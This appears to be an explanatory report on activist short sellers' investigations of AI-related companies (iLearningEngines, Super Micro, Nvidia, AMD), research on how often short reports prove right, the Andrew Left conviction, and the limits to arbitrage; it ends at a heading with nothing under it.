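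Hindenburg examined the AI much less thoroughly. Its investigators found one mention of machine learning on archived web pages from 2017 and no patents in the company's name. They also saw nothing distinctive about the technology in a presentation of the services sold by the Oklahoma firm. They did not report using the product. A company could have good software and no patents, so these findings are only weak evidence against the AI.

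*ILearningEngines Shares Tumble as Hindenburg Says It's Short* (Sapienza, 2024) reports that the shares fell as much as 60%, to $1.28, on the day Hindenburg published its report, and that iLearningEngines said it believed the report contained misleading statements. But investors had lost more in dollars before the report came out, when the company's market value dropped from $1.5 billion to around $500 million, by Hindenburg's own account. On August 12, the first trading day on which some early shareholders could sell, the price at one point was less than half the previous session's high. Hindenburg took the early selling as a sign that insiders knew the company was worth less than its market price, although early investors often sell as soon as they can.

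The company filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2024 and moved to liquidation in March 2025. In April 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Chidambaran and the former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi, with fraud. They allege that the two men used forged contracts and sent investors' and lenders' money to supposed customers, who sent it back as revenue (Stempel, 2026). They also allege that at least 90% of the company's 2023 revenue was fabricated. The case has not been tried, but the charges closely match Hindenburg's main allegation. Three weeks before prosecutors announced the charges, Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that defended Chidambaran, announced that a judge had permanently dismissed a class action by investors.

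Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out that the charges describe conventional accounting fraud and do not concern the AI at all. It also says the executives allegedly responded to the short report by giving a lender a false contract confirmation and making more round-trip transfers. If so, the short report at first led to more deception, and the false claims ended only when the company ran out of money.

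### Super Micro

Super Micro Computer was a harder target, because its products and much of the demand for them were real. The company builds servers around AI chips, and its market value had risen from $2.2 billion at the end of 2021 to about $35 billion when Hindenburg attacked it in August 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that Hindenburg accepted there was a case for buying the shares. Analysts expected revenue to grow by 87% the following year.

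Hindenburg Research's *Super Micro* made allegations about how the company counted its sales and who ran it. The SEC had charged Super Micro in 2020 with booking more than $200 million of revenue too early, and the company had paid $17.5 million to settle. Hindenburg claimed that similar practices had resumed within months. Former salespeople described sending distributors partial shipments at the end of a quarter, based on invented forecasts, so that the company could count the sales early. Several executives who had left during the first scandal were back, including co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who had resigned in 2018, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in 2023.

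Over three months, the investigators interviewed former employees, customers and resellers, read lawsuits and company records from several countries, and went through more than 45,000 import and export transactions. They concluded from the transactions that shipments of Super Micro parts to Russia had roughly tripled since the invasion of Ukraine, despite American export bans. They also found in trade records that two suppliers run by the chief executive's brothers sent more than 99% of their exports to the United States to Super Micro, which had paid them $983 million in three years.

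A few of the findings were about the technology. Super Micro had called its liquid cooling, which keeps densely packed AI chips from overheating, its competitive edge. At an industry conference, an engineer from one of the brothers' companies told Hindenburg Research that the cooling equipment on Super Micro's stand was theirs. An employee of GMI Cloud, which rents out computing power, said that about 45 of its 256 Super Micro servers (17.5%) had malfunctioned. These findings came closer to testing a product than anything Hindenburg reported about iLearningEngines, but they were individual accounts, with no failure rate for rival servers.

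The day after Hindenburg published its short report on Super Micro, the company delayed its annual report and lost a quarter of its value, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer tumbles 25% on 10K reporting delay*. How much of that fall Hindenburg caused cannot be determined. The auditor, Ernst & Young, had raised its own concerns with the board in July, so the delay might have happened without the short report. Super Micro accused Hindenburg of misleadingly presenting information that the company had already published.

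Those concerns had also led the board to investigate. Lawyers and forensic accountants working for a special committee reviewed nine million documents and interviewed 68 witnesses. Ernst & Young resigned in October 2024, and Super Micro announced the results in December. According to Wollman and Ford (2024), in *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO*, the committee found no evidence of misconduct by managers, expected no change to the latest accounts, and judged it reasonable to have rehired nine people who had left after the first scandal. It did find lapses, for which the finance chief was mostly responsible, and recommended replacing him. The shares rose as much as 22.5%.

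The best available evidence is against Hindenburg on the accounting, though it comes from a review that Supermicro commissioned. The review also covered exports, where it looks less reassuring. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Liaw, along with a Taiwan sales manager and a contractor, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors date the scheme to 2024, the year of the review, according to Gerut (2026), *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered the servers as if for its own use and sent them on in unmarked boxes.

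The alleged scheme also shows how a company's internal checks can fail after a public warning. Super Micro's compliance staff began an audit of the Southeast Asian customer in late 2024, at the height of the crisis over its accounts. Prosecutors say the sales manager arranged for a friendly auditor to conduct it. For a stricter inspection in August 2025, the group allegedly filled warehouses with hundreds of dummy servers.

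Super Micro's shares fell 33% in a day, and short sellers made an estimated $860 million. The company is not a defendant and said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. By October 2026 the contractor had pleaded guilty and Liaw had pleaded not guilty, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The third man had not appeared in court.

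The smuggling charges seem to vindicate Hindenburg only in part. Hindenburg had named Liaw and warned about exports, but it had linked him to old accounting problems, and its evidence of illegal sales was mostly about Russia. It correctly identified a company with weak controls and a man whose return was a warning sign, but it did not find the conduct that prosecutors later charged. An investor who sold short because of the accounting allegations would have gained when the shares fell in August 2024. One who held on would have faced the December rebound, then waited until March 2026 for a fall caused by the smuggling charges rather than the accounting allegations.

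### Nvidia, AMD and sales to China

In 2026 the most prominent short reports on AI shares were about who was buying the chips. Culper Research published one on Nvidia in May, when the shares were near their peak of $235.74. Culper disputed Nvidia's claim that its business in China had fallen to nothing after the United States tightened export rules in April 2025, though it wrote that it was not betting against AI. It alleged that Chinese demand still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing chips in Nvidia's 2026 financial year. It also alleged that the chips were smuggled into China or stayed in Southeast Asia with firms that rented their computing power to Chinese companies.

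*Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (Hong, 2026) describes how Culper used trade records, company filings and interviews to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that Culper believed the Chinese company Alibaba was secretly financing. A Megaspeed employee told Culper that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited data centres linked to the firm every few months. Culper also called his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, uncomfortably close, though it did not establish that the two were romantically involved. Nvidia had defended Megaspeed before the report. In November 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had repeatedly sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion.

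By mid-November 2026 Nvidia's shares had fallen 27.9% from their May peak, to about $170, and Huang had lost his post over an affair with Alice Huang, whom Hong calls a suspected Chinese spy. These events make Culper look prescient, but they don't confirm its main allegation, that a fifth of Nvidia's revenue came from China, which nobody has shown publicly. The 27.9% fall is a raw price change over six months, not an abnormal return, and the scandal could have hurt the share price even if Nvidia's sales figures were right.

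On November 19, the short-selling firm Hunterbrook targeted Nvidia's rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). It had looked for AMD firmware, the low-level program that starts up a server's processor, in software updates from the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems. According to Faisal (2026), in *AMD Shares Plunge 8% After Short Seller Says Its Firmware Kept Reaching*, Hunterbrook found at least six versions newer than March 2025, when the US government put IEIT on its export blacklist. AMD's shares fell as much as 11% during the day and closed 7.72% lower. AMD rejected the claims, and Hunterbrook conceded that it could not prove a violation.

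The method is unusually easy to check, since anyone who can download the same updates can repeat the search. A newer firmware version inside a Chinese update shows that IEIT obtained it, but not whether it came directly from AMD or from somebody else. The stock fell nearly 8% before anyone could know the source.

Another case is too recent to judge. On October 28, Culper disclosed a short position in the AI chip designer Cerebras Systems, according to EconoTimes' *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems* (2026). Cerebras was due to publish its quarterly results two weeks later.

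### What the investigators tested

None of the five reports on Nikola, iLearningEngines, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD measured what an AI model can do or tested a safety claim. The investigators asked whether a customer existed, who owned a supplier, where a shipment went, or whether a truck's engine was running. Hunterbrook did analyse software, but only to establish that it was there. An AI researcher would first have asked whether iLearningEngines' platform worked, but the investigators didn't need to answer that, because a company without customers is worth little either way.

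This makes sense because whether a customer exists is a yes-or-no question that other investors can quickly understand and a prosecutor can take to court, while a model that performs somewhat worse than its developer suggests is a matter of degree. Short sellers would also have little private knowledge to trade on when anyone can use the model, since independent testers publish scores quickly, as Artificial Analysis did within a day of Kimi K3's release. They would have more of an advantage with products that outsiders cannot try, and the Nikola method carries over well to those. Former employees could say whether people were secretly doing part of an "autonomous" service's work, or whether a developer had really run the safety tests it described.

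Investors could learn little from the companies' replies. Every company that answered rejected the reports in similar terms, whether the allegations later held up, failed or remained open. Investors seem to have trusted a detailed response more, since Super Micro's shares rose after its board's review, but later charges have undermined even that review's reassurance about exports.

Confirmation also came slowly. Nikola's founder was convicted about two years after Hindenburg's report, and prosecutors took almost 20 months to charge the iLearningEngines executives. The table sorts the main allegations by target and by their status in early December 2026.

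| Target | Confirmed | Contradicted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Nikola: the video showed a truck rolling downhill | – | Super Micro: faulty servers, and cooling technology that belonged to a related company |
| Revenue and customers | – | Super Micro: sales booked too early (contradicted by the company's own review) | iLearningEngines: mostly fake revenue (prosecutors allege the same, no verdict yet); Nvidia: hidden Chinese demand |
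| Governance | Super Micro: return of executives from the first scandal; Nvidia: chief executive's closeness to a Megaspeed executive | – | iLearningEngines: undisclosed ties to its main partner |
| Legal exposure | – | – | Super Micro: parts reaching Russia; AMD: firmware reaching a blacklisted company |

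## How often are short reports right?

Five investigations are too few to give a success rate, and several of their main allegations were still unresolved in early December 2026. Finance researchers have assessed hundreds of short reports and campaigns going back to the 1990s. The success rate ranges from 6% to more than 75%, depending on what counts as right.

### Ways of keeping score

The quickest test of a short report is whether the share price falls when it comes out, but this only measures whether investors believed the report, and they can be wrong. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and its shares fell 11% that day. The company rebutted the claims and the price recovered, so the report looked like a failure. But Brendel and Ryans note that the SEC later found violations related to the issues Markopolos had raised. General Electric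 agreed to pay $200 million to settle in December 2020.

The price a year later has had more time to reflect the facts, but it also reflects a lot of other news. Activist short sellers also tend to pick shares that already look expensive. Brendel and Ryans found that targets had beaten the market over the 90 days before a report, so some would probably have fallen back without the report. A fall over the next year is good evidence for a report that argues only that the shares cost too much, but much weaker evidence for an allegation of fraud.

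The strictest test of a short report is whether an official act confirms it. The company may restate its accounts, correcting figures it has already published. The SEC may bring an enforcement case, a court may rule against the company, or an exchange may delist its shares. Even a sound report may never be confirmed this way, because the SEC weighs the cost of an investigation against the likely penalty before opening one. Delisting is also ambiguous, since exchanges remove companies for missing a filing deadline as well as for fraud.

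### Working back from known misconduct

Karpoff and Lou (2010) examined short interest, the number of shares currently sold short, in companies that regulators had caught misstating their accounts. Short interest rose steadily above its expected level over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and it rose most where the misconduct was severe, which suggests that short sellers as a group notice trouble early.

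To learn how often short sellers are right, a researcher has to start from their bets and follow what happened to every target. Starting from known frauds is not enough, because traders who bet against every expensive company would also have bet against many of those frauds, along with many honest businesses.

### Reports by research firms

Ljungqvist and Qian (2016) studied 126 reports that 17 professional short sellers had published by 2011. To be included, a short seller had to have disclosed a bet against the company and published more than one report. According to Brendel and Ryans, who built on this sample, prices fell after reports that presented new information, even though the short sellers had little money to push prices down themselves. They must therefore have persuaded other investors, who did most of the selling.

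Brendel and Ryans extended the sample to 351 reports by 25 authors. The average abnormal return was −4% from the day before publication to the day after, and −34% by the end of the following year. More than three quarters of the targets did worse than the market in those three days. Over the rest of the year, the median target did 41% worse than the market, but slightly more than a quarter of targets beat it.

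Returns over the first three days were a poor guide to returns over the year. The 242 targets that made no public response had an average abnormal return of zero over three days but −31% over the year. Brendel and Ryans's figures only partly support their view that the early price move is an effective indicator of a report's merit. The silent companies were somewhat more likely than the others to restate their accounts later (17% against 12%) and about as likely to face an SEC accounting case (7% against 6%).

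Official confirmation of a report was much rarer than a fall in the target's share price. After the reports, 25% of the targets left their exchange, 15% restated their accounts, and 6% faced an SEC accounting case. Similar companies that activists had not attacked almost never faced such a case, so 6% is far more than chance would produce. The delistings are weaker evidence, because about 3% of targets left their exchange in the month of the report, while similar companies were already leaving at a rate of 1% to 2% a month.

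Fraud allegations appeared in 54% of the reports. Even if the 6% of reports that led to SEC cases had all alleged fraud, at most about 11% of the fraud allegations (0.06 / 0.54) would have led to a case. Kartapanis (2019) found that about 30% of fraud allegations were eventually confirmed, in a sample drawn mainly from Seeking Alpha, a website where investors post research. The samples and standards of proof differ, and many true allegations probably never become SEC cases.

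### Campaigns by hedge funds

Hedge funds also bet publicly against companies. Appel and colleagues reported that, across 252 of these campaigns, the average abnormal return was about −3% from ten trading days before the announcement to ten days after. It reached −7% over a window that ran to day 100.

*Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2023) extended the study to 323 campaigns by 53 funds between 1996 and 2019. The average abnormal return was −7% over the 41 days around the announcement and −10% by day 100, with no rebound. Funds might time their announcements to coincide with bad news, which would exaggerate the campaigns' effect, so Appel and Fos looked separately at campaigns announced at investment conferences, whose dates are fixed in advance. The fall after these campaigns was larger, about 11%.

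Appel and Fos then checked whether later events bore out the allegations, leaving out campaigns that had only called the shares too expensive. The success rate was 34%. Deciding what counted as a success took judgement. In 2013 the fund Kerrisdale Capital warned that the chip company EZchip was vulnerable to competitors. Six months later Cisco announced a rival processor and EZchip's shares dropped 18%, so Appel and Fos counted the campaign as a success. They also counted Bill Ackman's campaign against the supplement seller Herbalife, which he had called a pyramid scheme. Herbalife paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled consumers, but the regulator did not call it a pyramid scheme.

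Allegations that someone could have checked at the time, for instance against the company's internal records, made up 23% of the campaigns and were about two thirds more likely to succeed than the rest. If the 34% figure covers the same campaigns, roughly one in two checkable allegations succeeded, compared with three in ten of the others.

Investors were slow to distinguish the campaigns that later events confirmed from the rest. In the 41 days around the announcement, the average abnormal return was −10.8% for confirmed campaigns and −6.9% for the others. After 200 days, the gap had widened to about 25 percentage points. Appel and Fos caution that an event confirming an allegation will often lower the price itself. Still, the early figures suggest that companies facing allegations that are never confirmed initially lose, on average, about two thirds as much value as companies facing allegations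 that are later confirmed.

How heavily traders shorted a company before the report came out is a better early sign of whether the report is right. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas summarize their study of activist fraud campaigns, which compared targets that were heavily shorted before the allegation with those that were lightly shorted. A year later the heavily shorted group had done 25% worse, even after adjusting for the activist's track record. Auditor changes, restatements, class actions and delistings were also more common in that group. The link was stronger where shorting was expensive or risky, which makes sense because a trader needs good information to justify a high fee.

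The table lists the success rates from these studies, by what each counts as right.

| What counts as right | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Share price did worse than the market over three days | 351 reports, 1996–2018 | more than 75% |
| Share price did worse than the market over the rest of the year | 351 reports, 1996–2018 | just under 75% |
| Later events bore out the allegation | Hedge-fund campaigns with specific allegations, 1996–2019 | 34% |
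| Confirmation of a fraud allegation | Mainly Seeking Alpha posts | about 30% |
| Company left its exchange | 351 reports, 1996–2018 | 25% |
| Company restated its accounts | 351 reports, 1996–2018 | 15% |
| SEC brought an accounting case | 351 reports, 1996–2018 | 6% |

About a third seems the most defensible figure for specific allegations, though it is probably somewhat low, since researchers can't confirm an allegation that nobody investigates. The 75% figure is too high because it includes companies whose shares fell for unrelated reasons, and the 6% figure is too low because it leaves out every true allegation that the SEC did not pursue or that had nothing to do with accounting.

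### Short and distort

A short seller can also make money from a false report. In a "short and distort" scheme, a trader bets against a company, spreads false bad news about it, and buys the shares back before anyone disproves it. Joshua Mitts (2020), a law professor at Columbia University, looked for such schemes in more than 1,700 pseudonymous attacks published between 2010 and 2017.

Mitts tested allegations by looking at how the share price moved afterwards. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $93 on an allegation. If the allegation is sound, the price should stay near $93 or keep falling. If investors find within days that it is baseless, the price should climb back towards $100. Mitts found such falls and sharp reversals after the pseudonymous attacks, and he put the resulting mispricing at more than $20 billion. He also found unusual trading in options, which can turn a small price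 move into a large profit. By comparing writing styles, he found evidence that authors who had lost the market's trust came back under new names.

His explanation is that a pseudonym removes the penalty for lying, because an author who loses a good reputation can drop the name and start again.

Appel and Fos found no V after hedge-fund campaigns, but they studied only named funds, so their result is compatible with his. Ahn and colleagues' study challenges his more directly. A third of the fraud campaigns in their sample showed a V within five days, but over longer periods those targets did no better than the others, so the rebound did not show that the allegation was false. They also found no systematic sign that short sellers had rushed to buy back their shares ahead of a rebound. A V can appear after an honest report if, for example, nervous shareholders sell too much on the first day.

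The evidence about buying back is weaker than it looks, because short-interest figures add up the positions of all traders. If an author buys back 100,000 shares on the first day while readers of the report sell 100,000 short, the total does not change. Brendel and Ryans found that short interest in target companies rose from 9% of the shares to 12% by the day of the report and then stayed high for 90 days. That could mean that authors kept their positions, or that they bought back while others sold short.

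Brendel and Ryans also compared anonymous and named authors and found no evidence of a difference in outcomes. But only 56 of their reports were anonymous. At the sample's 6% rate of SEC cases, one would expect three or four among them, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The sample also excludes anyone who published only one report, so it would miss a manipulator who used a new name each time.

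An average accuracy rate can hide how often anonymous reports are wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that short sellers publish 200 reports in a year. Named authors write 160 of them and are right in 128, or 80%. Anonymous authors write 40 and are right in 12, or 30%. Overall, 140 of the 200 reports are right, or 70%. An investor who knows only the 70% figure and sells after an anonymous report will be acting on a wrong report seven times out of ten.

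Suppose also that every report knocks 8% off the share price, and that the price recovers fully within a week if the report is wrong. After a week, the average fall is 5.6% across all 200 reports (0.7 × 8%), 6.4% for reports by named authors and 2.4% for anonymous ones. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would see a lasting fall and might conclude that manipulation was rare, although 28 of the 40 anonymous reports were false. The overall share of correct reports can also change without any author becoming less careful. If anonymous authors wrote half of the 200 reports at the same accuracy, the number of correct reports would drop to 110, or 55%.

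### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left, the defendant in the best-known American prosecution of an activist short seller, used his own name. He published as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. The Justice Department's investigation of short sellers apparently began with Mitts, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Andrew Left of Citron Research Indicted by the DOJ and Charged*. On June 1, 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Left of a securities fraud scheme and 12 other counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four counts.

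The prosecutors did not try to prove that Left's reports were untrue. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) that some of his targets did get in trouble with regulators for fraud. The 29 Citron reports in Brendel and Ryans's sample also look fairly good by the price test. Their targets' average abnormal return was −23% by 60 days after publication, compared with −17% for the whole sample.

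The case was about what Left told his followers while he traded. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, he made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by taking a position, publishing a comment that moved the price, and quickly closing the position. He often used options that expired the same day, and he placed orders to close at prices far from the targets he gave his readers. The department's July 2024 announcement of the charges, *Activist Short Seller Charged for $16M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, put his profits at $16 million or more.

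The department's main example is a recommendation to buy. In November 2018 Left wrote to a portfolio manager about the chipmaker Nvidia, "Do you want to make some fast money". Later that morning he bought options that would gain if the shares rose. He then told his Twitter followers that Citron was buying and that the shares would reach $165 before they fell to $120. The shares were trading at about $143.64 (not adjusted for later splits). Less than two hours after the post, with the shares at $150 to $151, Left sold everything he had bought before posting and made at least $960,000. The shares closed at $154 and dropped to $144 the next day.

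Left's defenders object that his disclaimer warned readers he might trade at any time. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (2026) reports the prosecutors' answer that he should have written that he would trade, because he already intended to. The judge's instructions to the jury drew on the idea of a half-truth, a statement that misleads by leaving out an important fact. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, argues that the judge took this idea from a Supreme Court case about what companies must tell investors when they register shares for sale. Block thinks it should not apply to an outside commentator and considers the instruction a good ground for appeal.

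A reader deciding whether to trust a report needs to know when its author plans to close the short position. An author who holds for a year earns most if the allegation is true, while one who buys back within hours earns the same either way. Quick exits are common among short sellers and have a legitimate purpose, since holding a short position for long is expensive and risky. Before Left's indictment, Muddy Waters was already telling readers that it intended to start buying back a "substantial majority" of its position on publication. After the indictment, it added "possibly all". Some of the investors who finance activist short sellers are waiting for the result of an appeal before deciding whether to continue.

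The jurors filled in an outdated form and convicted Left of an 18th count, lying to a federal agent, which had not been part of the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that he asked for a mistrial. The judge set sentencing for August 31, and Left said he intended to appeal.

### From accounting claims to AI claims

None of these success rates describes AI claims. The samples end in 2018 or 2019, before the release of ChatGPT, and the reports in Brendel and Ryans's sample focus on accounting, with an average of 1.82 accounting allegations each, against 0.36 about a product. The median target was worth about $531 million. A report like Hindenburg's on iLearningEngines, about suspicious revenue at a smallish company that had recently listed, fits this pattern well, even though the company sold AI. The same figures are of very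 little use for judging a report on Nvidia or a large model developer.

The hedge-fund campaigns are somewhat closer to the AI case. Their targets were larger, and 37.5% of the campaigns criticized a product or business model, while only 13.5% alleged fraud or accounting problems. But these were mostly commercial judgements, and Appel and Fos's scoring method would overstate how often critics of AI companies are right. They counted the EZchip campaign as a success because a strong competitor appeared within six months. Strong competitors appear so often in AI that nearly anyone who predicted that a developer would lose its lead would soon be counted as right, whether or not the developer had exaggerated anything.

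Official confirmation has the opposite bias because it misses some accurate reports. A company that has misstated its revenue may have to restate it, but no regulator requires a developer to correct a benchmark score that overstated what its model can do. The developer can release a better model a few months later, and a short report that accurately described the exaggeration would remain unconfirmed. A report that an "autonomous" service secretly relies on people may also remain unconfirmed, unless the company told investors something false about costs or customers that a regulator could pursue.

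There is no success rate to adapt for safety claims, because neither study separated out allegations about testing or safeguards. A fall in the share price would also be a poor test of those allegations, because a company can neglect safety for years without losing customers.

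## What stops short sellers from acting on what they know?

A short seller can be right that an AI company has exaggerated and still decide not to bet against it, or bet and lose. Betting against an exaggerated claim takes money, time and luck, unlike textbook arbitrage, in which a trader buys something in one market while selling the same thing for more in another, without risking or putting up any money. Economists call the costs and risks that keep informed traders from correcting a wrong price the limits to arbitrage.

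### Prices set by optimists

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977), the economist Edward Miller explained how a share can be overpriced even when investors are right on average. Suppose 1,000 investors have valuations spread evenly from $20 to $60, and each can afford one share. If the company has 250 shares, the 250 most optimistic investors buy them. The price settles at $50, the valuation of the least optimistic buyer, although the average valuation is $40.

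The other 750 investors don't lower the price by staying away. Pessimists lower it by selling short, because every borrowed share they sell needs another buyer. If they sell 125 borrowed shares, the market needs 375 buyers and the price drops to $45. When borrowing is expensive or risky, fewer pessimists sell short and the price stays closer to $50.

Wider disagreement makes the problem worse, and AI divides opinion more than most businesses do. If valuations ran from $0 to $80, the average would still be $40, but the 250 most optimistic investors would pay $60.

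Miller's argument assumes that buyers ignore the pessimists who are missing from the market. Buyers who took them into account would offer less, and costly short selling would then delay the effect of bad news on prices without inflating prices on average. Li's finding that AI talk raises share prices for months before they fall back fits Miller's account, but investors who were slow to learn would produce the same pattern.

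### Who pays for the research?

Somebody also has to investigate a claim before short sellers can bet against it. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected everything research could uncover, nobody could profit from doing it. Nobody would then pay for research, and prices would stop reflecting its findings. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough to repay the researchers.

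Many small exaggerations survive because correcting them isn't profitable. Suppose an investigation costs $500,000 (an invented figure). If the report lowers the share price by 7%, roughly the average in the hedge-fund campaigns Appel and Fos studied, the investigator needs a short position of about $7.1 million to break even. If the price falls by only 2%, the position has to be $25 million.

### How a correct bet can fail

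The trader in the earlier example sold 1,000 borrowed shares at $50 and made money when the price fell to $30. Suppose the price climbs to $100 before it falls. Under American rules, a short seller generally has to deposit half the value of the shares on top of the money from selling them, so the account starts with $75,000. After that, it must hold at least 130% of the shares' current price, and many brokers require more. If the account falls below the required amount, the broker demands extra cash, which is known as a margin call.

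| Share price | Paper loss | Cash the account must hold | Trader's own money in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (start) | $0 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| $60 | $10,000 | $78,000 | $28,000 |
| $80 | $30,000 | $104,000 | $54,000 |
| $100 | $50,000 | $130,000 | $80,000 |

The first margin call comes when the price reaches about $57.70. If the trader can't pay, the broker buys the shares back and the trader loses about $7,700 plus fees. Even if the price then goes to $100 and down to $30, as the trader predicted, the trader earns nothing.

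Even a trader who meets every margin call may earn little. If the position stays open for two years and the share price averages $75, a borrowing fee of 10% a year comes to $15,000, leaving $5,000 of the $20,000 gain. The trader had to commit as much as $80,000, so the return is about 6% over two years, before any interest the broker pays on the cash.

A put option avoids the margin call. It gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose a one-year put on 1,000 shares at $50 costs $8,000. The trader can lose no more than that, however high the share price goes. If the price is $30 in month eleven, the trader can make a profit of $12,000. But if the price stays above $50 all year and falls to $30 in month thirteen, the option has already expired and the trader has lost the $8,000.

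### Clients who leave too early

Most professional traders bet with other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argued that this makes traders least able to act when their opportunities are best. Clients cannot follow the research, so they judge traders by past returns. When a mispricing widens, clients see only a loss, and some withdraw their money.

In their model, the money a fund has after a loss is:

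F₂ = F₁ × (1 − a × L)

How much money a fund has after a loss depends on how strongly its clients react. If a $100 million fund loses 20% and clients neither add nor withdraw money, it has $80 million left. If they withdraw another $20 million, it has $60 million, and the manager has to close positions that are now more promising than when the fund opened them.

Clients have good reason to leave after a loss, since it may well mean that the manager is bad at the job. Managers anticipate this and bet less at the start, so prices stay wrong even if no client leaves. Shleifer and Vishny modelled funds that buy underpriced assets. Short sellers face a harder problem, because their position grows as the price moves against them.

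Short sellers cut positions after losses, mainly when they had bet that a share was overvalued, and on average they lose money by closing. In American share-lending data, losses reduce later short selling but have no clear effect on how quickly prices reflect bad news, perhaps because other informed traders take over.

### Publishing to shorten the wait

The longer short sellers wait for a price to fall, the more they pay in fees and the more likely they are to face a margin call or an impatient client. Publishing their evidence may let them avoid the wait. Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, described this as a way for small traders to get around the limits to arbitrage. In the 124 American campaigns they studied, readers rushed to look up the targets' SEC filings, trading jumped, and existing shareholders sold.

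In the running example, suppose the trader publishes in the first week and the price falls to $40. Buying back then earns $10,000, half of what waiting for $30 would have earned, for a fee of about $100. The trader also avoids holding the position while the share price rises to $100. In standard theory, by contrast, an informed trader keeps quiet and trades gradually so that nobody guesses the secret. *See it Say it Shorted* (2023) starts from this contrast.

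An author who publishes to move a price quickly has a reason to leave things out. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) models an investor who finds a warning sign and may then learn what it means. The investor can bet on a rise or a fall before publishing, and so cares only about how far the price moves.

Suppose a company's shares cost $50 and the investor discovers that the average customer uses its AI assistant 20% less than before. Publishing this alone would lower the price to about $40. Further research may show that customers are leaving and the share is worth $25, in which case the investor publishes everything. But it may show that the average fell because many new customers use the assistant lightly, and that the share is worth $52. Publishing everything would then raise the price by $2, while publishing only the drop in use would lower it by $10. The investor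 therefore sells short and publishes only the drop, which is true but misleading.

Readers in the model partly allow for this, and react less to a bare finding from an author who usually investigates further. The investor is also less likely to publish a misleading report when someone else will probably reveal the truth before the bet closes. Independent testers can do so for an AI system on public sale, but not for an unreleased one.

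### Squeezes, lawsuits and investigations

In a short squeeze, a rising price forces short sellers to buy shares back, and their buying pushes the price up further. GameStop, a video game retailer, rose from under $20 to $347.51 in January 2021 as amateur investors bought its heavily shorted shares. The hedge fund Melvin Capital lost 53% that month. Andrew Left's Citron closed its bet against GameStop at a loss of about 100% and announced that it would stop publishing short reports. Ten trading days after the peak, the price was $51.20. Hillerberg (2026), in *Nvidia short sellers beat GameStop*, put short sellers' gains over those ten days at $13.3 billion, but much of that went to people who had not been short while the price was rising.

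A large company's shares can also jump without a squeeze. Nvidia told investors on November 17, 2026, that its board did not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The board reinstated him on November 23, and *Michael Burry and Elon Musk Disagree on NVIDIA* (Moadel, 2026) reported the shares up 32% that afternoon at $165.83. Anyone who had sold short at the previous close, about $126, was losing about $40 a share, however well they had researched Nvidia's sales.

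Companies also fight back. Owen Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* (2012) examines firms that threatened or sued short sellers, asked the authorities to investigate them, or tried to engineer a squeeze. Over the following year, these firms' shares returned about 2% a month less than expected. The short sellers were mostly right that the shares were overpriced, and the firms' resistance probably helped keep them that way.

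Regulators have sometimes sided with the company. In February 2019 Germany's financial regulator banned new short positions in Wirecard, a payments firm, for two months. It later filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists who had reported on suspicious accounting. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, and it collapsed within days. American short sellers now also have to consider Left's conviction before they publish and trade.

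### Disclosure rules

American rules require a broker to have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow the shares before a client sells them short. If a share falls 10% in a day, then for the rest of that day and the next, short sellers may sell only above the best price buyers are offering. Neither rule prevents a patient trader from building a position, though the second can slow short selling on the day a report comes out.

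US exchanges publish the total short interest in each company twice a month, without naming anyone. The European Union requires anyone who is short more than 0.5% of a company to be named publicly, so the company can identify whom to sue. In October 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring investment managers with short positions of at least $10 million, or 2.5% of a company's shares, to report them monthly to the agency, which would publish only totals. A federal appeals court told the SEC in August 2025 to reconsider the rule's costs, and that December the agency postponed the first reports until 2028.

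Short sellers may benefit from disclosure of total short positions that doesn't name them. *Publicizing Arbitrage* (2020) examined earlier US rule changes that made short-interest reporting more frequent. After the changes, prices reflected the information behind short positions sooner, and short sellers ran less risk of waiting too long for a correction. More frequent totals work a little like a short report by alerting other investors that somebody has doubts.

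### Hindenburg and Burry

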